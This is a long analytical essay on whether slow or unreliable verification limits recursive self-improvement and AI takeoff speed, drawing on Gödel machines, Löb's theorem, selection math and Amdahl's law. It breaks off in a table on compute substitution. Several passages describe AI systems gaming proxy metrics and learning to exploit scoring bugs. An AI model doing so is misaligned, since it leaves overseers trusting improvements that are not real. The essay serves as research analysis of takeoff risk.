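# Verification bottlenecks in recursive self-improvement and AI takeoff speed

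## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

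The explosion comes from repeating that step. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. The successor is the next system in the chain. It doesn't have to be a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a spread-out arrangement of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers, in which the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with distinguishing a system that gets better at improving in this way from one that gets better at its tasks.

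Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of the work the AI must do. Forethought includes cases in which humans still do nearly all of it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam uses "fast takeoff" to mean a surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. A slow takeoff would take many years. Both academics and people at the leading AI companies are now considering the prospect of takeoff. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Chan, Winter and others (2026).

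Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. So AI already speeds up some AI research. On one view, whether this leads to a fast takeoff depends on how well and how quickly anyone can tell which proposed changes are improvements.

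### One change on its way through the loop

Suppose an AI system at a large developer proposes a new rule for the order in which a model sees its training data. The AI system is here the generator, meaning whatever proposes a candidate: an answer, a code change, a research idea or a new model. A verifier is whatever judges the candidate, be it a proof checker, a test, an experiment, an AI judge or a person. (Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, use "verifier" only for checkers with a guarantee of soundness and call the fallible ones judges. The broad sense covers both.)

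Before any code is written, someone has to judge whether an idea is worth trying when hundreds of others could use the same machines. Anthropic says that its staff, working with capable models, now come up with far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. Skill at picking the ones that will be worth the effort is called research taste.

The next step is to check whether the code correctly implements the idea. Tests catch some faults. Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change to its codebase, and estimates in hindsight that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. In research code, a missed bug can make a good idea look useless or a useless one look good.

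The developer then trains two small models, one with the new rule and one without, and compares their test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. If the loss is slightly lower with the new rule, the team must decide whether the drop exceeds the chance variation between runs, and whether it will hold in a model a thousand times larger. It may not hold at that scale. In one project that Anthropic describes, AI agents found methods that did very well in the test setting but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

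A large training run shows whether changes work at scale, but a developer can afford only a few such runs, and a run that combines twenty changes shows only their joint effect. A lower test loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful model, because test loss is a proxy metric, a measurable score used in place of the quality one cares about. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a long-standing gap between models that score higher on accuracy and models that users find more productive.

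Finally, the developer decides whether to adopt the new model as the base for the next round. Benchmarks may not settle this decision. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes two coding benchmarks built this year to separate models that had nearly tied on older ones. GPT-5.5 leads on DeepSWE, which rewrites its tasks so that models cannot have memorised them, while Claude leads on FrontierCode, which requires code that is fit to merge into a real project as well as able to pass its tests. Both results can be correct, so the developer still has to decide which quality it wants in a successor, and a third benchmark would not make that choice for it.

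### The argument in five steps

A verification bottleneck is a limit on progress that arises because checking candidates, rather than producing them, is slow, unreliable or resource-intensive. The argument that such a bottleneck will hold back an intelligence explosion is as follows.

1. Gains compound from one generation to the next only if the process keeps real improvements and discards false ones.
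2. Sorting the real from the false takes a verifier.
3. The verifier must stay reliable as the candidates grow stronger than it is.
4. A large share of AI research is hard to verify: no quick, automatic and trustworthy test reveals its quality.
5. So the loop runs slower than the ability of AI systems to generate ideas suggests.

In his June 2026 essay *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, the economist Christian Catalini argues that a loop compounds only if each idea is verified after it is generated, because later steps assume that the idea holds. Unverified output accumulates as what he calls "idea debt". When ideas become abundant, the constraint becomes establishing which of them are correct. The technical paper *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that more resources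 speed up a search, but that the search becomes recursive self-improvement only when a criterion that tracks genuine capability determines which changes are kept, and when the resulting gains improve the ability to find and validate further changes.

Premise 1 may be too strong, since one could reply that selection with an unreliable judge can still produce progress. Premise 3 is true of some verifiers and false of others. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that, in tests on hard problems, the stronger of two models had the larger gap between the problems it could solve and those on which it picked out its own correct answer, and that using a weaker outside verifier made the picking worse. Proof checkers don't have this problem. Catalini gives the example of an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture about distances between points, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Finding the proof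 took eighty years and a detour through algebraic number theory, but checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Premise 3 therefore applies to verifiers that have to understand a candidate to judge it.

Good did not need such a premise, because a machine that meets his definition surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, including judging designs for machines. Present systems do not meet that definition, so the argument is strongest for the years before one does. It keeps some force afterwards because checking also involves waiting for training runs to finish, which is not an intellectual activity.

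Most of the disagreement is over premise 4, and Catalini does not support the argument on this point. He sorts fields by how easily their results can be verified and by how far apart the ideas combined in a discovery are. Results are easy to verify in mathematics and software but hard to verify in business strategy and much of frontier science, where he writes that recursive self-improvement "grinds to a halt". He places AI research among the fields that are easy to verify, in the quadrant he labels "The Rapid Takeoff", because it is "instantly benchmarked, self-grading". Someone who shares his views on verification and AI research should expect fast progress in the domain that matters for an intelligence explosion.

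Lambert takes the opposite view of AI research. He argues that agents will do well at lowering a single number, but that the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures at once, which is too broad a target for a search to converge on. Anthropic takes a position between the two, saying that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. Catalini offers no measurement to support his placement of AI research, and the two coding benchmarks with opposite winners are hard to reconcile with it. He is surely right about part of the field, though, since making training code run faster while it passes fixed correctness checks can be graded automatically. How large that part is, and how much progress it can produce alone, are empirical questions.

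### Error, cost and direction

Under one label, writers make three separate claims about what goes wrong when checking is hard.

In the error form, the verifier passes bad changes and the gains stall. For example, the developer adopts the data-ordering rule, which looked good only by luck, and uses it as the baseline for the next experiments. Chen and colleagues trace this sort of failure to the definition of self-improvement, in which a system produces a "better" version and "better" means whatever an evaluator scores higher. If the evaluator is wrong in a consistent direction, the loop improves the wrong thing. The clearest case is gaming the score, which means raising a proxy metric without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

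In the cost form of the argument, people can tell good changes from bad, but doing so uses scarce human time, computing power or calendar time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this with two cost curves. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Their model covers the whole economy and assumes a human checker. In AI research, an experiment often does the checking, which takes processor hours and weeks of calendar time. But human checkers have already become scarce at Anthropic, which says that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

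A developer can save time and compute on verification by accepting more errors. Skipping a check saves a week but lets more bad changes through, while requiring a second large run catches more of them but takes longer and uses more compute. A laboratory's speed is therefore weak evidence against a bottleneck unless one also knows how many of its changes later turn out to be worthless.

Unlike the other forms, the direction form remains even when every check is easy and correct. Nobody can check whether the research asked the right question. The developer might spend two years perfecting the order of its training data when it should have abandoned the training method altogether. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in". Other failures show up in numbers that the loop already tracks, such as the variety of its outputs. But a loop can produce honest, varied and stable results while optimizing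 for an objective that is no longer worth pursuing, and recognizing this requires criteria from outside the loop. Chen and colleagues also split the task of setting a direction in two. Judging a proposed direction is a kind of verification, and researchers can test how well AI does it. Deciding what the candidate questions should be comes before any verification, and better verifiers do not provide that ability.

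Anthropic answers the direction form of the argument by pointing out that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On this view, humans could keep setting direction, which is a small share of the work, and AI would still produce compounding acceleration. The reply is good for the near term. It is weaker against an explosion, which would squeeze many years of incremental progress into one, so the next big idea would be needed much sooner.

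### What "slower" can mean

The argument's conclusion is that takeoff would be slower, by an unspecified amount. *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks the claim it examines into a quantity (here general intelligence), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Slow checking could affect the acceleration in any of three ways.

A verification bottleneck could delay an intelligence explosion without changing the shape of the growth curve, if checking is slow now but speeds up along with everything else. Catalini allows that if simulations become realistic enough to stand in for the real world, verification will become one more use of computing power and the bottleneck will disappear.

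Verification could limit how much AI speeds up research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the pace of the whole. If a tenth of research time goes to verification, and verification never gets faster, research cannot exceed ten times its old speed, however fast the other work becomes.

A toy model by the computer scientist Solomonoff, retold by Forethought, shows how a fixed checking time slows an intelligence explosion. In the model, AIs doing research double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and after four years the speed goes to infinity. If each cycle also includes half a year of checking that can't be shortened, the cycles last 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 0.75 years and so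 on, approaching half a year. After four years there have been two doublings instead of infinitely many, and in the long run speed quadruples each year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Forethought proves that, in general, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle of the loop takes, its "generation time", shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A minimum generation time rules this out, but growth can still be faster than exponential, because each cycle may bring a larger proportional gain than the last. For example, if capability starts at 2 and each cycle adds the square of the current value, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, even though every cycle takes equally long. A minimum checking time therefore does not prove that takeoff will be gentle. A cap can also be very high. In the future that Anthropic considers most likely, people still set directions and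 judge results, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Finally, there could be no explosion. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, a million generations will gain less in total than twice what the first one did. Accumulating errors, or a research direction with little left to find, could produce that pattern. Lambert expects a milder slowdown, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". Models become central to building their successors, but friction reduces the gains, and progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

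### Limits with other causes

Critics often conflate the verification argument with other arguments for a slow takeoff. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) rightly lists evaluation difficulty, diminishing returns and limits on computing power as separate objections. One way to distinguish them is to imagine an oracle that can tell instantly, without using any resources, whether a proposed change is an improvement. The oracle would remove a verification bottleneck, but the other two limits could remain.

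Even with the oracle, ideas would still become harder to find. Forethought uses a growth model from the economist Charles Jones in which the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β (above zero) makes each further idea harder to find. The formula has no term for checking. Naam's scepticism is not about checking either. He thinks each improvement contributes too little to the next, and estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The shortage of training data, the subject of Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, would also remain.

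A shortage of chips is harder to separate from a verification bottleneck. The oracle would not supply the processors that train and run the successor, so part of the shortage would remain. But developers also use computing power for experiments solely to find out whether a change works, and the oracle would make those experiments unnecessary. When a researcher waits three weeks for machines to test an idea, the delay comes from both the shortage of chips and the need for verification.

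## Whether improvement requires reliable judgment

Together, the first three premises require a verifier that stays reliable as the candidates grow stronger. Logic and arithmetic partly determine how reliable it has to be. The strictest standard is that a system should prove every change beneficial before making it.

### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way. One part works on its current task. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for replacement code and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and the utility function, which defines success. When the searcher finds such a pair, the program runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the searcher. Leaving the program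 alone would let the search continue, so the proof also shows that switching now has higher expected utility than waiting for something better. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

The Gödel machine has an ideal verifier. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a valid rule, so it can't admit an incorrect theorem, and checking takes almost no computation. The difficulty is in finding the proof. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take more time or memory than it has. Requiring proof of a language model's improvements would prevent mistakes, but it would also exclude nearly every improvement. To prove that a new data-ordering rule helps, for example, the axioms would have to determine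 how a network with billions of parameters responds to a particular body of text, and nobody knows how to write such axioms.

Proof has a second problem when the new code is smarter than the old. Fallenstein and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point out that an agent can reason about smarter successors only in the abstract, because if it could predict their every action, it would already be as smart as they are. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The old system therefore has to approve how the new one makes decisions without knowing what those decisions will be.

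Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits which children a parent can approve in advance. Suppose parent and child use the same axioms, and the child acts only when it has proved that the action is good. To approve the child, the parent must prove that whatever these axioms prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. A system that proved this for every P would therefore prove every P, including the false ones. The parent can still approve a child with weaker axioms, but that child can approve only a still weaker one, so reasoning power declines with each successor.

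*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* reports work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that models agents approving the construction of very similar agents, like tiles repeating across a floor. The two researchers found technical ways around the Löbian obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

The obstacle has little bearing on takeoff speed, because it affects only agents that insist on proving their successors trustworthy. A developer can settle for the weaker claim that the next system is reliable if the present one is, or simply test the successor. MIRI was stricter because its purpose, as stated in its *New report* (2015), is to keep the outcome of an intelligence explosion aligned with human interests. A mistake about a far more intelligent successor's goals might be impossible to repair, whereas a mistake about the order of training data delays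 work by a few weeks.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe that working systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates and outside tests. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, depends on benchmarks made by people. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these systems lack a necessary ability. The mathematician John von Neumann had argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines that match or surpass them. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar "introspection threshold": a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it contains an adequate description of itself and can simulate and modify what it describes.

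They prove part of this for idealised programs. A self-contained program that can rewrite itself completely and deliberately must contain such a description, along with an interpreter to run it. They acknowledge that extending this result to language models is a conjecture. Their construction also still needs judgment, because it assumes an evaluation function, and whether each version is better than the last depends on how good that function is. I think the conjecture fits an isolated program better than a laboratory, where an AI system designing a successor can read the training code, train the successor and measure it without simulating its own weights.

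### Whether checking is easier than doing

If proof is out of reach, the self-improvement loop has to rely on evidence that is easier to obtain, and there is a long dispute about how easy it is to obtain. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from tasks such as sudoku, which take a long time to solve and a moment to check. His "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to check a task's solutions, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei counts a task as verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's true quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

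Some AI research tasks meet all five conditions, such as making a fixed piece of training code run faster. Testing a data-ordering rule fails the second condition because it requires a training run, and choosing a research direction fails the first. Wei also mentions tasks where a solution is harder to check than to propose. For example, a person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years.

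As evidence for the law, Wei says that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. This makes the evidence one-sided, because it includes few of the tasks on which the law predicts failure. His more useful point for takeoff speed is that people can make a task easier to verify by working on it in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but good test cases let people check any number of solutions quickly. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. Premise 4 therefore describes the present state of AI research and could become less true. New research has no answer key, though, so people have to prepare tests that can identify a good result nobody has seen yet.

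John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, thinks people have generalized too much from examples like sudoku. The belief that verification is easier than generation often comes from the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture supports that belief only for problems of this kind. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually halts, which is trivial, even though no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

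Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that a customer doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't understand, he can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Other commenters made the same point about proofs. It is hard to tell whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes, but whoever made the number can prove it by supplying the primes.

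Wentworth argued that verification becomes hard when someone is trying to fool the verifier, because a check then has to work on every possible input. He said reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If a missed error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a fault. He added that finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming one that someone has pointed out is usually easy, so one AI can search for faults in another's work and a person can check its findings. Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* also gives the example of a model that points out possible bugs in code.

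Christiano asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise after someone has explained them. He had looked at results from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, since flaws that stay hard to recognise would also be hard to recognise as examples. For software, Christiano's argument is stronger than Wentworth's, because an attacker can prove a flaw is real by breaking in. But another commenter pointed out that confirming individual faults never establishes that none remain.

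Of Christiano's two suggestions, the critic is more useful for AI research. A critic that points out bugs in training code would help a great deal, because a bug is a specific fault that one can confirm. Sending back whatever lacks clear evidence has a greater drawback. No one can certify that a change will help in a model a thousand times larger, so a developer that insisted on certification would discard many good changes along with the bad. The Gödel machine has a more severe form of this limitation, because it must prove that a change is useful before making it.

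In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes verification is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than his slogan that it is easier than generation. Takeoff speed depends on the stronger claim. If a design takes ten days to produce and one day to check, then by Amdahl's law, faster designing alone can speed up the work at most elevenfold. Even if Christiano is right that checking is easier in almost every field, verification could still become a bottleneck unless it also gets faster.

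### Selection without understanding

Evolution produced human beings without any judgment about which changes were worth trying. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that it also didn't slow down much, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, also works without such judgment. It calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes and repeats, without anyone checking whether they make sense.

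Evolution and gradient descent are good counterexamples to the idea that a verifier must understand what it judges, but both still need a verifier. Evolution tests each organism by whether it survives and reproduces, and gradient descent tests each step against a loss that people chose. Evolution's test took a lifetime for each organism, over millions of years. Gradient descent is fast because its test is a calculation. The question for AI research is how many decisions a calculation can settle.

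A crude test can still go a long way if there are many candidates. Suppose a developer has n candidate changes, and the true quality of the changes follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A judge gives each one a score. Scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A candidate that scores z standard deviations above the average is then, on average, r × s × z better than the average candidate. Picking the one with the highest score therefore gains

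r × s × E[max of n],

where the last term is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 100 it is about 2.5. So a perfect judge gains 2.5s, a judge with r = 0.5 gains 1.25s, and even a very poor judge with r = 0.2 gains half of s.

On these assumptions, premise 1 is too strong if it means that the loop must sort its candidates correctly, because any judge better than chance picks an above-average change. But extra candidates are a poor substitute for a better judge, because the last term grows slowly. A judge with r = 0.5 would need about two million candidates to gain as much as a perfect judge does from 100. AI makes candidates easy to produce, so using more of them may sometimes be worthwhile, but only if two million candidates are also easy to score.

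A change can be better than the average candidate and still be harmful, because most random edits to a well-tuned system make it worse. If the average candidate is worse than the present system by s, picking the highest-scoring of 100 improves the system on average only when r exceeds 0.4. With r = 0.3, the chosen change is on average a quarter of s worse than what it replaces. A developer that knew how poor its judge was would keep the old system, but one that trusted the scores would keep adopting high-scoring changes that, on average, made the system worse.

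The formula also depends on enormous errors being rare, as they are in a normal distribution, so that a very high score is good evidence of quality. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common, but true quality does not, the candidate with the highest score is usually the one with the largest error. The expected gain then shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided that the errors are unrelated to quality. If true quality has an equally heavy tail, so that a few changes are enormously better than the rest, some of the gain remains.

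A simplified case shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose the judge is perfect, except that one candidate in a hundred triggers a bug that gives it an unbeatable score regardless of quality. With 10 candidates, the chance that none triggers the bug is 90 percent, and the expected gain is about 1.4s. With 100 candidates, the chance falls to 37 percent and the expected gain to 0.9s. With 1,000, the winner has almost certainly triggered the bug, and the expected gain is close to zero. A person could fix this by investigating suspiciously good scores. That person would be a second verifier, which the loop needs for cases where the first fails. An AI system that has learned to seek high scores will also find such bugs more often than chance would.

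### Judging a successor by its results

Nobody has to predict whether a successor will be better if they can build it and test it. This addresses much of the Vingean problem, since a system that cannot predict its successor's actions can still observe them afterward. It also means that a developer can move on before it finishes checking.

Suppose one generation in ten fails, and finding out whether a generation failed takes one more cycle. A developer that waits for each result spends two cycles per attempt and advances 0.45 generations per cycle. A developer that starts the next generation immediately loses two cycles only when a generation fails, so it advances about 0.82 generations per cycle. Even if half of all generations failed, going ahead and rolling back failures would yield 0.33 generations per cycle, compared with 0.25 for waiting. Slow checks therefore delay progress less than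 the waiting time alone suggests, as long as mistakes are found soon and can be undone.

The ability to build better successors matters most for an intelligence explosion, but it is among the slowest abilities to verify. Developers can't fully tell whether a model has improved at this until its successor has done some work. Until then, they rely on proxy tests, such as coding problems and small research tasks, which miss some bad changes.

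The damage depends heavily on what share of the proposed changes are good. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 changes, 10 percent of which help, and the test passes 90 percent of the good changes and 10 percent of the bad ones. It passes 90 of the 100 good changes and 90 of the 900 bad ones, so half of what the developer accepts is bad. If good ideas become scarcer and only 1 percent of the changes help, the same test passes 9 good changes and 99 bad ones.

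Only half of the accepted changes are bad, compared with 90 percent of those proposed. Any test that passes good changes at a higher rate than bad ones will raise the share of good changes. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* contains a similar proof for small models that check their own reasoning, showing that checking guarantees improvement as long as the rate of verification errors stays within bounds. Whether accepting a half-bad mixture moves a research programme forward depends on how much harm the bad changes do. If they are merely useless, the developer gets the full benefit of the 90 good changes, plus some clutter, but if they do as much harm as the good ones do good, the net gain is zero.

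A second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first, passes 81 of the remaining good changes and only 9 of the bad ones. Now 10 percent of the accepted changes are bad, but 19 of the original 100 good ones have been lost. If the second test instead repeats the errors of the first, it passes the same 180 changes, and half are still bad. If the errors overlap only partly, so that half of the 90 bad changes exploit a weakness both tests share, about 38 percent of the accepted changes are bad. Further tests with the same weakness will not remove those 45 changes.

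### Better judges in each generation

A more capable successor may be a better judge as well as a better researcher, in which case premise 3 holds automatically. Under the selection formula, if r and s stay the same and each generation picks from 100 candidates, every generation gains the same amount, so progress is steady rather than explosive. If r rises, the gains grow, up to the limit set by a perfect judge. If judging fails to keep up and r halves each generation, starting at 0.8, the total gain over all future generations is only 4s, and half of it comes from the first.

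*Position*, a paper on what it calls "intrinsic metacognitive learning", argues that agents must learn to evaluate and adapt their own learning, because fixed improvement procedures fail to carry over to new kinds of task and struggle to keep up as agents grow more capable. This seems right about what full autonomy would require, but it doesn't show that agents will develop this ability along with their other abilities.

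Someone also has to establish that the successor judges better than its predecessor. If the developer trained it on the predecessor's verdicts, the two will accept many of the same bad changes, so their agreement is poor evidence of better judgment. In the example above, the second test was no use when it shared the first one's errors, and making it faster or more confident would not have helped. Developers need an independent source of evidence, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a user who has work to get done. With enough of that evidence, each generation could quite plausibly judge better than the last. Only experiments can settle how well models judge without it.

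### How much loss a loop can stand

In the Interconnects essay "Lossy self-improvement", Lambert gives three conditions for an explosion. The loop must be closed, so that models produce further models. It must amplify itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions. He says that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the last stage of training lies in getting the final 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also says that as a developer applies more agents and computing power to a problem, more of the work is repetition.

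Lambert had made part of this case a year earlier in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025), which contrasts AI research with Go. AlphaGo could far surpass human players because it had to deal with nothing outside the game, whereas training a good model is not a closed system. Lowering the loss is easy to check, but Lambert did not think it was what held training back. For example, when his team worked on Tülu 3, an open model, they found that a small set of synthetic data for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find rather than something anyone could have reached by incremental optimization.

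The example supports Lambert's argument less than he thinks. Nobody predicted the effect, but a broad set of tests revealed it, and AI agents can run such tests on many more datasets than people can. In the 2025 essay, Lambert also cited the lack of discoveries by AI as a reason to doubt that coding skill would lead to new research ideas. That reason no longer holds, because an OpenAI model has since disproved Erdős's conjecture. His point about the final few percent is stronger. A change that helps one ability and quietly harms five others takes many tests to judge, and the number needed grows with the number of things a model can do.

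Some of the friction he describes would remain even with a perfect verifier. He borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which the next step gets harder the further science gets in understanding intelligence.

Lambert doesn't estimate how large the losses are, and their size determines whether they prevent an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky uses a factor k, borrowed from nuclear physics, for how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. The process grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose k would be 1.2 if every accepted gain were real, but a fifth of the gains are false. Then k falls to 0.96 and the explosion never starts. If k would have been 2, the same errors lower it to 1.6 and the explosion still happens. Imperfect judgment is therefore decisive only when the loop is close to the threshold. Naam estimates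 that the loop is five to ten times too weak, in which case even perfect judgment would not be enough.

Delay works differently from error, as Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows. He offers the reactor as a simple example of growth and disclaims any argument by analogy. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile, the neutron multiplication factor (k) was 1.0006, but 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons alone gave a factor of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so it could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, and it doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

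In the analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, research that machines can check within minutes corresponds to prompt neutrons, and research that needs a long training run or a person's careful judgment corresponds to delayed neutrons. If AI progress sustains itself only when both kinds of research contribute, slow checks set the pace, even if they apply to a small part of the work. If the quickly checked research can sustain progress alone, slow checks barely delay it.

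## Economic models of how much slow checking delays progress

Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate of what slow checking costs. Suppose checking takes a share s of research time and never gets faster, while AI makes all the other work a times faster. A year's work then takes s + (1−s)/a years, so research as a whole goes

1 / (s + (1−s)/a)

times faster. If s is 0.2 and a is 10, research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the other work took no time at all, research would go only five times faster.

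In this example, checking takes 20 percent of the time before the speed-up and 71 percent after it, so further improvements to the other work help less. Making that work 1 percent faster originally made research 0.8 percent faster, but now makes it only 0.29 percent faster. A laboratory that extrapolated from the early benefit of AI would overestimate the later gains.

AI may also speed up the checking. If checking becomes b times faster, s/b replaces s in the formula. With b = 2, research goes 5.6 times faster instead of 3.6, which exceeds the fivefold limit that applies when only the other work speeds up. With b = 10, research goes ten times faster and checking is no longer a bottleneck. The further checking falls behind, the more developers gain by automating it, so they will probably try to speed it up.

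*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the human effort that AI-assisted work requires. A task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI agent cannot predict what the person wants. People must specify what they want, verify the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces, and Liang assumes that the effort for each grows in proportion to E. A better agent therefore lowers the effort per decision, but a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice the effort. Liang admits that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows directly from the assumptions.

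This model includes checking as human effort per decision, and Liang allows that automatic tests or formal proofs could stop that effort from growing with the task. But checking accounts for little of the human effort in Liang's simulations. In a run where 30 percent of decisions are novel, the total is 0.84 units per decision, with 0.30 for specification, 0.49 for correction and only 0.05 for verification. With a much more capable agent that catches most of its own errors, the total falls to 0.36, of which specification is still 0.30 and verification is 0.02. Liang chose the effort values behind these results rather than measuring them. If they are roughly right, the human work that remains as agents improve is mostly telling them what to do, which belongs to the direction form of the argument. The model also excludes agents that pursue goals of their own, so it sets no limit on a fully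 automated loop.

### Replacing judgment with experiments

Amdahl's law treats research as one queue in which every check holds up the next step. A developer can work on other projects while it waits for a result, and then its limit is how many checks it can run at once. To describe this limit, economists use a research production function, a formula for how fast knowledge grows given the resources that go into research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use

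rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K is the computing power it uses for research, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems contribute, and θ is a constant. As in Jones's growth model, λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last.

The function F combines computing power and labour into a single quantity of research effort. Its most important parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough additional labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply eventually limits research effort. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, more labour always helps but with steadily falling returns. The table shows how much research effort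 rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, with a weight of 0.2 on computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 251 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 650 |

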